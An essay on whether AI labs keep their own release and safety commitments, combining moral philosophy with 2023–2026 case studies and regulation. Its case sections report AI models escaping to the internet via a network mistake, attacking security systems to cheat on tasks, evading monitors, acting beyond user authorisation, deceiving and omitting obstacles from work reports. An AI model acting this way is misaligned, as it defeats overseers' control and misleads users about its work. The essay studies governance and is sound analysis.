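A rule that would work well if everyone followed it may work badly when some people don't. Hooker therefore tests rules by supposing that about 90% of people accept them. Take ten labs, and suppose that any lab outside the rule has no safeguards, while labs with a competitor clause use it as soon as they may. The number of labs without safeguards is then:

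| Labs that accept the rule | Rule: always keep the safeguards | Rule: keep them unless a rival has none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 |

The strict rule and the competitor clause do equally well if all ten labs accept them. At Hooker's 90% acceptance level, the strict rule leaves one lab unguarded and the competitor clause leaves all ten unguarded. *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, by Hooker and Fletcher, discusses Michael Ridge's proposal to test rules at every level of acceptance instead. If each number of accepting labs from zero to ten gets equal weight, the strict rule leaves an average of five labs unguarded and the competitor clause leaves about nine.

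These numbers omit what the faithful labs lose, and they matter only if safeguards protect someone. If every dangerous user moves to the one unguarded lab, the other nine bear those losses without protecting anyone. Lyons thought it unfair to require burdensome restraint in such a case, and Douglas Portmore argued that people would have no sufficient reason to comply. Hooker reports Parfit's answer that the best rules would include one against making sacrifices that do no good at all.

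Parfit's exception is much narrower than a typical competitor clause. A filter that stops one group in ten from getting help with a weapon still does some good, so a lab couldn't use the exception to justify removing the filter. A sensible rule might let the lab spend the filter's budget on something that protects more people, but not keep the money.

Fairness can also count against releasing. Glover contrasts voting with pushing a car uphill, where anyone who stops pushing makes the others work harder. Staying home on election day doesn't make voting harder for anyone else. A lab that drops its safeguards is like the person who stops pushing, because it takes customers from labs that keep theirs. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of lecture notes on Glover, points out that failing to do one's share may be unfair even if it burdens nobody.

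### Preventing disaster

Hooker's code includes an overriding rule to prevent disasters, even if this means breaking a promise or telling a lie. This addresses the objection that rule consequentialists would follow their rules even when doing so led to catastrophe. The rule doesn't allow people to break a promise for slightly better results, because it applies only when far more is at stake.

Both sides of the argument about AI releases can appeal to this rule. A lab that has promised its customers a model by March should break that promise if the model could help someone start a pandemic. But a lab that has promised to hold a model back may argue that it should break its promise too, because otherwise a reckless competitor will lead the industry and cause something worse.

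A lab that releases a model to keep a reckless rival from leading has more to prove than a lab that holds back. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the rival leads and 7% if this lab does, and that releasing gives this lab an even chance of taking the lead. The release then removes 1.5 percentage points of risk. If it also adds 2 points by making everyone hurry, the overall risk rises by half a point. A lab that holds back may also fail to reduce the risk, since a rival may supply the dangerous model anyway, but it doesn't have to show that its own leadership would make the world safer.

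The rule also leaves open how bad an outcome must be to count as a disaster. *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions* considers whether this vagueness is a problem for the theory. The vagueness is a problem for a company because the people who decide whether to invoke the rule may also want to launch.

### Could every lab reason this way?

Under Immanuel Kant's test, a person may act on a principle only if they could will that everyone act on it. The test is meant to expose people who claim a permission for themselves that they would deny to others. False promises fail the test because, if everyone made them, nobody would believe a promise and making one would achieve nothing.

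For a Kantian, every lab could act on the principle "I will release a dangerous model if a rival would otherwise get ahead" without defeating its purpose, whereas false promises would stop working if everyone made them. But a lab that wants all labs to hold back can't consistently will that they all release. If a lab is happy to race, the Kantian needs a further argument against release, perhaps that no rational agent could will a practice that might destroy that agent.

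A more careful lab might adopt the principle of holding back if the others do and releasing otherwise. If every lab adopts this principle, they may all hold back or all release, and the test doesn't determine which. The principle is easier to defend if it includes a duty to help bring about joint restraint, as METR's escape clause did. A lab could do this by saying publicly what would make it stop and letting others check.

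Glover objects to tests of this kind when they ignore what others will actually do. A country that disarms because it wants every country to disarm may be destroyed if the others stay armed. Kantians can include such facts in the principle they test. But a lab that includes every relevant fact about its rivals may end up asking only what its own release would change, which is Lyons's problem again.

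### Reasons that a rule shuts out

In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), Joseph Raz explained how a rule can do more than count in favor of one option. He introduced *exclusionary reasons*, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. In one of his examples, Colin promises his wife that he will make decisions about their son's education only in the boy's interests. An expensive school might prevent Colin from giving up his job to write a book. He may care a great deal about writing it, but he has promised not to choose a school for that reason. He still has to work out which school is best for his son.

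A framework can likewise exclude rivals' launches as a reason to release a model. Managers still have to interpret the test results, and the lab still loses sales if it waits, but they have agreed not to base the decision on those losses. A competitor clause allows them to consider rivals' launches again.

Raz thought people should accept an authority's judgement in place of their own when this helps them act better on the reasons that apply to them. A similar argument supports a standing rule for managers who know they underestimate risk just before a launch. Raz also distinguished clear mistakes from great ones. Someone adding thirty numbers may be wrong by thousands and not discover it without redoing the sum, while a tiny error can be obvious, for instance if the total is a whole number but exactly one of the thirty was a fraction. Similarly, a lab could set its rule aside when something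 has plainly gone wrong, such as testers running the wrong model, without reconsidering whether waiting is worthwhile.

John Rawls's *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955) makes a related distinction between rules that summarise past decisions, which people may depart from in unusual cases, and rules that define a practice. A baseball batter can't claim a fourth strike on the grounds that it would be best on the whole this time, though he can argue that the game should have different rules. Rawls thought promising was such a practice. People who make a promise give up the freedom to decide later whether to keep it by what seems best overall, although the practice may excuse them in some extreme cases.

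Anthropic described its old policy both as a living document and as a public commitment. "Living document" suggests a summary of the company's best current thinking, which it could revise as it learned more. "Public commitment" suggests a promise, and on Rawls's account the company could not justify breaking it merely by showing that doing so would have better results.

### When the stakes are high enough

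Many people think it is wrong to impose a serious risk of death on others without their consent, even for a good purpose. In online debates about Anthropic, critics argue on this basis that nobody may build something that could kill everyone, just as nobody may murder a person because another killer is after the same victim. Defenders compare the company to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a dying patient. The critics reply that a surgeon needs the patient's consent, and the labs haven't obtained the public's.

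Threshold deontology is a compromise between these positions. On this view, a moral constraint holds even when breaking it would do somewhat more good, but no longer holds when the stakes are high enough. For example, it might be wrong to torture one person to save two others but permissible to do so to save thousands. Larry Alexander objected that any threshold seems arbitrary, since adding one more endangered person can make a forbidden act permissible.

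In debates about AI, the larger difficulty is that almost any argument for release can meet the threshold. If the threshold is a million lives, a lab would meet it by believing that its release would lower the chance of human extinction by 0.02 percentage points, since that equals an expected 1.6 million of the roughly 8 billion people alive. Nobody can estimate the chance that precisely, so a lab could nearly always find an estimate high enough to permit the release.

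A useful threshold would therefore have to cover the quality of the evidence as well as the size of the stakes. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, proposes that AI developers should not impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. He also wants people without a conflict of interest to take part in the decision, because he thinks even those who have worked hard to make a system safe can't be trusted to look critically at its dangers. Overwhelming evidence is rare, so his principle would usually favour waiting, which could do harm when a rival is already causing damage that a safer product would reduce.

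The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reached a more permissive conclusion when he explained why he was joining Anthropic. He thinks the company is probably good for the world on balance, because it is unusually likely to do useful things that only frontier labs can do well, and these outweigh its contribution to the race. He is less sure of this than he would like to be, but he also thinks someone can be right to work on safety at a company that does more harm than good. Such safety work is easier to defend than George's choice, because George would be doing the weapons research himself. A manager who approves an unready model is in a position much closer to George's, and Carlsmith's argument doesn't justify that approval.

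### What does a lab owe after a revisable promise?

Even if a lab that had promised nothing would be right to release, a lab that promised to hold back has an additional reason to wait. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon bases the duty to keep promises on assurance. Suppose one person deliberately leads another to expect that they will do something, knowing that the other wants to be sure of it, and both understand this. The first person must do it unless the other agrees that they needn't or they have a special justification. Giving a warning or compensation isn't enough.

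Scanlon also describes weaker duties. People should take care not to create false expectations if others would suffer a significant loss by relying on them. Anyone who creates one, even carelessly, must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss, and a timely warning may be enough.

A public policy that a lab may revise falls somewhere between these cases. Readers who know the lab can amend the rule can't expect it to last forever. But if the lab can amend the rule whenever it becomes inconvenient, the policy gives them hardly any assurance. One reasonable reading is that the lab must follow the rule until it has openly changed it, and must give people enough notice to protect themselves. The public can't release a lab from a promise as a friend could, so a fair amendment procedure has to substitute for consent.

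A recruit who might turn down another job because of a lab's safety policy needs to know early that the policy could change, and a rival that copied the policy needs time to reconsider its own. Members of the public who have never heard of the policy lose protection without having relied on it. Any complaint they have must rest mainly on the general duty not to endanger people, which doesn't depend on a promise.

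Anthropic's 2026 revision raises the question of when a lab should give notice of a change to its commitments. According to Drake Thomas, an employee whom thezvi quotes, early discussion of something like the new policy was widely accessible to staff in January 2025. The public learned of the change thirteen months later. Anthropic could have said in the version it published in May 2025 that the central promise was under discussion, although discussing a change isn't the same as deciding on it and companies can't announce every draft.

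A lab can be right to break a promise and still owe something for having made it. Oliver Habryka, a critic of Anthropic, called the old policy unworkable and thought the company was right to abandon it, but he wanted people to hold the company accountable. Accountability would include an apology, a clear explanation and more care with the next promise. Thomas accepted that he and others had shown poor judgement by presenting the policy as firmer than it was. He suggested that Anthropic describe its new undertakings as things it is "committed to under this policy", while Habryka wanted it to say only that it was "intending" to do them. On Scanlon's account, a stated intention creates a weaker obligation than a promise, but it gives staff and rivals less reason to rely on what the lab says.

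## Do labs keep their rules when a release is at stake?

A lab's record of following its rules partly determines how much staff and rivals can rely on them. Researchers have compared companies' promises with what the companies publish, but these studies barely cover launch decisions, so evidence about those has to come from individual releases.

### Sixteen companies and the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine more signed within about a year. The commitments include testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased weights and reporting publicly on what the models can do.

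Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them from what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company scored a point only if its own documents showed that it had kept the commitment. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

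Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, so the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must have averaged a little over 50%. But a zero only means Wang and colleagues found no public evidence. Companies have good reason to keep quiet about how they guard their weights, and some of the signatories hardly develop models.

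The scores also don't show whether the pledges changed what companies did. A company that was already following a practice in 2023 got the same credit as one that adopted it because of its pledge. None of the 30 questions covers whether a company held back a model that failed its tests, so a company could score 100% and still release every model on schedule, including those that failed.

### What the frameworks commit labs to

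Safety frameworks address holding models back, and companies that signed the Seoul commitments of 2024 had to publish one by early 2025. Anyone can check whether they did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies that published a framework and six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Some of the eighteen signed after the summit. A third of them had therefore failed to publish a document whose content was largely up to them.

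Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it for consistency. Frameworks scored lower for wording such as "we may consider" than for "we will".

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scale is deliberately demanding, since it measures a young industry against others that have had decades to develop their methods. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

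The most important criterion here is whether a company commits to stop development when it can't put the required safeguards in place. The highest score was 50%, which only four companies reached.

| Company | What it promised | Where the promise was weak |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | To halt development at the Critical level | It didn't cover withdrawing a model already in use |
| Anthropic (version 2.2, since replaced) | To pause training of more capable models | It was vaguer about models already deployed |
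| Meta | To stop development if mitigations fail | It applied only if the model "uniquely" enabled the threat |
| xAI | That it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | It applied only if the risks were "material and unjustifiable" |

Most of the frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as a pause, and they often leave unclear who has the final say. A lab can hardly break a framework like that. If the company "may" pause, it complies whether it pauses or launches, so even a perfect record of compliance doesn't show how the lab behaves under pressure.

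OpenAI could score 83% in the White House study and 33% from SaferAI because the study gave credit for taking any action at all, such as outside testing, while SaferAI rated how precisely a company had committed to future actions. Neither score measures whether a lab delayed a release when its own rules required it to.

Stelling and colleagues assumed that companies follow their frameworks, and they warn that they may have overrated companies that don't. Their example is xAI, which had committed in its framework to share evaluation results but released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which labs usually publish them. xAI's draft framework had also contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. xAI left the thresholds out of the final version, published in August. It broke no rule by removing them because the draft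 wasn't binding, but a study that scores only the final text would not show that xAI had dropped thresholds its model exceeded.

### A launch without a safety report

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, the safety report it normally publishes with a major model. The company said it left the report out because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

The White House commitments included a promise of public reporting, but for the first seven signatories they covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time. On a literal reading, the rule didn't apply, so OpenAI's explanation was a good defence. The omission is still hard to explain by pressure to avoid a delay, because the company could have launched on the same day and published a report afterwards. Anyone could see that the report was missing, but outsiders couldn't check whether the model was as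 unremarkable as OpenAI said, since a report would have contained much of the evidence.

The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, under pressure from competitors, had cut the time for safety testing of new models from months to days. Shorter testing breaks a rule only if the rule sets a minimum testing time, and outsiders would normally hear about it only from the testers.

### Holding back Mythos

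In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model for cybersecurity. It released a safer version in June, and its head of product management told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that launch (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

No threshold in Anthropic's scaling policy required the company to hold the model back. The policy, rewritten two months earlier, had thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, sabotage and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Anthropic's managers chose to hold it back anyway, soon after giving up the company's general promise to wait. A defender of case-by-case decisions can fairly cite this as a success, because the written thresholds had missed the danger.

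The cost is harder to judge. Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales, but outsiders don't know how much it would have earned, or how much it could have sold with the computing power it had. They also couldn't check whether the partners-only period was longer or shorter than the danger warranted, because there was no published standard for when it should end.

OpenAI also released a model gradually that summer, but partly at the government's request. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June the Trump administration asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer. That launch is weak evidence about OpenAI's own rules or its managers' caution, since a company can't easily refuse a government request.

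### Astra and the Critical threshold

Astra is the clearest case of a published threshold delaying a frontier model. It also shows how much such a rule leaves to the lab's discretion.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements | Its framework requires safeguards during development at the Critical level |
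| Announced 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models, with the largest run still on hold | It chose to, mainly after the break-in at Hugging Face |
| 28 August | Restarted the largest run | It judged the new security adequate |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra | It judged the safeguards sufficient under its framework |
| Late September | Stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days | It chose to, after another model got onto the internet |
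| 28 September | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | The model fell short of an internal standard |
| 17 November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra | It judged that this model was ready |

The framework had described the Critical level before Astra existed. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. It announced the restrictions the next day. Managers could act this quickly because they didn't first have to debate whether such a model called for special measures.

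The pause in training was separate from the restrictions on Astra, although news reports often conflated them. OpenAI paused training of several of its latest models while it repaired the weaknesses that had let other models break into Hugging Face. Astra had no part in that incident. No capability threshold seems to have required a general pause, and OpenAI said it was taking the time it needed to meet its standards. In August, then, a rule required the restrictions on Astra, but managers decided on the wider pause when the danger became obvious.

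The rule also didn't specify how long OpenAI had to delay Astra. It required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI's leadership made the final decision on whether they did. OpenAI released the model 27 days after the first announcement. The company had said from the start that it would eventually release the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), so only the timing and safeguards were undecided.

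There was evidence that the safeguards had improved. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around the model's training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters backed up the model's own refusals. In separate tests, the researchers gave the models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

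OpenAI's framework doesn't give a figure for deciding whether 8.5% is low enough, and Stelling and colleagues had found no company that set a measurable limit of this kind. Some of the evidence also weighed against release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, disclosed that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's and that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers told it to try. Monitoring was one of the safeguards the release depended on. Another company could have applied the same rule to the same results and waited longer.

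OpenAI didn't publish a figure for what the delay cost, but it said the new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" and that many tasks were still on hold in mid-August. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. These are substantial burdens for a company short of computing power, though much smaller than losing a whole generation of models would be.

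OpenAI accepted the drawbacks of a pause without a matching commitment from its main rival. Days before OpenAI announced the pause, Anthropic said that its own most capable models didn't need one as long as it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The Greek technology publication InfoCom reported that OpenAI has since cited the pause as a safety decision it had to make without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. This counts against the view that competition always prevents restraint. It is weaker evidence that labs would accept long delays, because a four-week pause is unlikely to erase a lab's lead.

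OpenAI decided that the safeguards were sufficient, though outsiders could check parts of that decision by examining the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment tests by Britain's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models. OpenAI also informed the White House voluntarily.

### A second escape

OpenAI's confidence in its repairs was premature. On 20 September, 23 days after the largest training run restarted, a research model in training exploited a mistake in the network settings and got limited access to the internet. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the improvements made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough.

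OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to a summary of the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* by the Chinese technology site ITHome. This went well beyond OpenAI's existing procedure, introduced in August, under which staff were expected to pause a suspicious activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

The second pause suggests that OpenAI's managers meant what they said about safety, since they again stopped expensive work when something went wrong. But it also shows that their judgement can be wrong, because they had restarted the run after judging the environment secure. OpenAI's framework relies on the lab's own judgement at that point, so a rule to wait until the safeguards are adequate is only as reliable as the lab's ability to tell when they are.

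### The model OpenAI shelved

A week after the escape, OpenAI cancelled its planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. In testing, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its task and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

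A bar suggests a rule, but OpenAI hasn't published it. Jain also said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off, which sounds more like a case-by-case decision. The model had improved in some ways. It was less inclined to give up on hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. That strength may be connected with the weakness, since a model that keeps trying has more chances to do something nobody authorised.

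OpenAI's public framework does little to classify this case. Its thresholds concern dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI had already released one model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, so capability alone did not rule out a release. The day after the cancellation, the company described its *safety cases*, structured arguments that a model's risk is acceptable, as "an aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported that the company was still working on a framework to codify its training practices. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore best counted as restraint under an internal standard, though how much discretion managers used in applying it is unknown.

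OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its annual developer conference, where a new model would have been welcome. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, arrived on 17 November, 17 to 47 days after GPT-6.1 Astra would have appeared. Customers could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, which limited the loss.

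OpenAI faced less competitive pressure than usual that month because the heads of the leading labs had just called for slower progress. It also had a commercial reason to wait, because customers don't want an assistant that misreports its own work. A software company might hold back a product with that fault even if nobody considered it a safety problem.

### Did the bar stay where it was?

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported its work, so the release of GPT-6.2 Astra is a test of whether the company kept to that standard. The new model matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, according to system card passages that thezvi quotes. OpenAI also found that the new models were easier to trick into answering forbidden requests, and adjusted them to refuse more.

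This doesn't prove that OpenAI lowered its standard. GPT-6.2 Astra may have been much better than the shelved GPT-6.1 and only slightly worse than the model already on sale. There may also be a large difference between leaving out an obstacle and misstating what the model did. Comparing GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed would settle the matter, but reports of the cancellation said only that GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations and didn't identify them. If OpenAI had published the tests and the pass mark in September, readers could have checked the November release against them.

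OpenAI was under pressure to launch by then. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI said the new model beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. This does not show that competition influenced the decision, but a fixed pass mark would have been most useful at a time like this.

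Independent assessors came too late to judge this launch. On 16 November, the day before the launch, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR and two other organisations to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Apollo's team of six will work there for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the arrangement but thinks it falls short of Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

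OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* the day after the release. It describes the year's pauses and the cancelled model as parts of a system that requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and accepts that this slows releases. The system now includes a control room that can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. Engineers no longer have to build a shutdown into each project, which makes stopping quicker and removes one practical excuse for carrying on, but somebody still has to give the order. The account is good evidence of how OpenAI now intends to work, but weaker evidence that a settled rule produced each of the earlier decisions, because OpenAI wrote it after making them.

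### Releases that nobody sees

These cases can't show how often labs keep their rules, because outsiders see some outcomes much more often than others. Suppose a lab's rule calls for a delay ten times, and the lab delays six of the releases and launches the other four anyway. If it announces half of its delays and journalists discover a quarter of its breaches, the public sees three delays and one breach. The lab then appears to keep its rule 75% of the time, when the true figure is 60%.

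Public evidence can also understate how often a lab keeps its rule, because many delays probably look like ordinary slips in a schedule that the lab never published. Suppose a lab delays six releases to keep its rule and breaks the rule on four others. If it announces only one of the delays and journalists discover two of the breaches, it appears to keep its rule a third of the time. A few well-publicised cases from one company, in a year of unusually visible accidents, are compatible with almost any underlying rate.

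A lab's motives are also hard to observe. It may hold a model back because the model is expensive to run, because a better one is nearly finished, or because an accident would embarrass it before a share sale. Axios reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for stock market listings. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, but he also thought more of its researchers would have left if it hadn't paused. Several senior safety staff had recently left. A delay protects the public equally well whatever the motive, but a lab that delays a release to keep its researchers may not do so once they stop worrying.

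The most informative case would be one in which a clear rule required a long delay to a launch the lab badly wanted, while a rival was about to take the lab's customers. None of the cases from 2025 and 2026 meets all these conditions. OpenAI read its rule as not covering GPT-4.1, no threshold applied to Mythos, and the standard for GPT-6.1 Astra was private. The August restrictions on Astra come closest. OpenAI did what its framework required in that case, but it also decided for itself when it had done enough.

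Judging rules only by the delays they cause would also underrate them. If a rule leads engineers to prepare early, as Alder's did, the safeguards are ready on launch day and the release doesn't have to wait. In June 2025, as OpenAI's models approached the High threshold for biology, the company announced that it was strengthening its safeguards, expanding its tests and consulting outside experts. The framework may have done more good there than it did with Astra. But a lab without a framework might have made the same preparations, and there is no delayed launch to show whether the framework made a difference.

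## What could hold a lab to its commitment from outside?

OpenAI wrote the rule that restricted its work on Astra, interpreted it, and decided when it had done enough to comply. An outside mechanism takes at least one of these jobs away from the lab. Four questions help compare such mechanisms: what they require of a lab, who checks compliance, what the consequences of a breach are, and whether the lab can rewrite the rule before breaking it.

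### Laws that enforce a lab's own words

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires AI developers to publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, and to follow it, which had previously been voluntary. The law's main requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final text dropped the ban.

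The European Union asks for more. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to keep developing, selling or using a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements another way.

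| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it binds a lab to do | Publish a framework and follow it | Much the same | Proceed only if systemic risk is acceptable |
| Who checks | The attorney general; a state emergency office receives incident reports | The attorney general, and a new office in the state's financial regulator | The European Commission's AI Office, and in most cases outside evaluators |
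| What a breach costs | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can the lab rewrite the rule first? | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days | Yes, on similar terms | Yes, if it explains the change and sends the AI Office the new text within five working days |

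A lab in California could apparently loosen its framework on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish its reasons up to 30 days later. A waiting period before a looser rule takes effect would close this gap, but neither state requires one.

The American fines are also small. California's maximum for one violation, $1 million, is about 18 hours' revenue for the smallest company that SB 53's main duties cover, whereas a fine of 3% of annual revenue is about 11 days' revenue for a company of any size. In the worked example of the two labs, Alder gained 2 units by releasing an unready model instead of delaying it. If each unit is worth $10 million, Alder would wait only if the penalty were above $20 million, twenty times California's maximum. A 3% fine would be enough for any company with annual revenue above about $670 million. A public finding that a lab had broken its own framework would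 probably hurt the lab more than California's fine, because staff and customers would hear about it.

A company that signs the European code writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and could set them loosely, but it has to justify them to the AI Office. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a particular model, and can fine the developer if it refuses. Neither state law gives officials that power.

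### When a strict promise becomes a liability

A duty to follow one's own framework makes strict promises riskier than vague ones. Suppose that in any year there is a chance p that a strict rule will apply to a launch, and that following it would then cost the lab G. Let F be the fine for breaking the rule, and B the value of the trust that a strict rule earns with staff and customers. When the rule applies, the lab chooses the cheaper of complying and paying the fine. It will therefore publish the strict rule only if

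B > p × min(F, G),

and keep it only if F > G. With p at 20% and G at $30 million, the results are:

| Fine | Trust is worth $3 million | Trust is worth $8 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Strict rule, which the lab breaks | Strict rule, which the lab breaks |
| $40 million | Vague rule | Strict rule, which the lab keeps |

The example assumes that officials catch every breach and that people believe a strict rule until a lab breaks it. In the first column, a higher fine just leads the lab to replace a strict rule it would break with a weak one. The lab will adopt and keep a strict rule only if the law sets a minimum standard or people value strictness more.

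SB 53 requires a lab's framework to cover subjects such as thresholds, safeguards and the security of model weights, but lets the lab decide how strict to be on each. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. thezvi takes this as evidence that the company will, if necessary, submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". OpenAI also has a governance framework alongside its Preparedness Framework.

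Keeping two documents may be better than weakening the voluntary one to reduce legal risk, but the duty to comply then applies to the document written with lawyers in mind. SB 53 still gives the voluntary policy some legal weight, because the law forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A lab that claimed to be following its voluntary policy while breaking it could be liable for the claim.

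Anthropic has called for a law that depends less on what labs choose to write in their own frameworks. Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws suited a time when the risks were unclear, and that regulators should now treat frontier models more like aircraft. Qualified third parties would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. A lab couldn't escape such a law by editing its framework, though somebody would still have to decide how much risk is unacceptable.

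A lab also can't change ordinary liability law. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over the break-in at Hugging Face, and that the plaintiffs argue the agents' autonomy is no defence. As thezvi quotes him, Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply with AI legislation, but he doesn't think liability is enough by itself. One reason to agree is that courts act after the harm, and no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns.

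### Promises made together

A law binds a lab's competitors as well as the lab. In 2026 the industry tried to get some of that benefit through joint commitments.

Lab employees signed the July petition "Pacing the Frontier" to urge Washington to back a framework for slowing AI development. OpenAI helped shape the wording, according to Axios. The petition committed no company to anything, but it showed managers that many of their staff would support a slowdown if rivals joined in.

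On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a plan with three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators:** each frontier lab gives outside evaluators continuous access like that of its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. **Democratic coordination:** labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments.
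3. **Global coordination:** democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei said that pacing meant taking enough time to make models safe, not halting training. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk.

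The leaders of the other leading labs supported Amodei but differed in how much they promised. Altman said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and later suggested that American and Chinese companies test each other's models before release. Berkowitz reported that Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. None of them named a speed, a date or a capability at which his company would slow down. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, people would know the proposal was a bid for regulatory capture.

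### The White House accord

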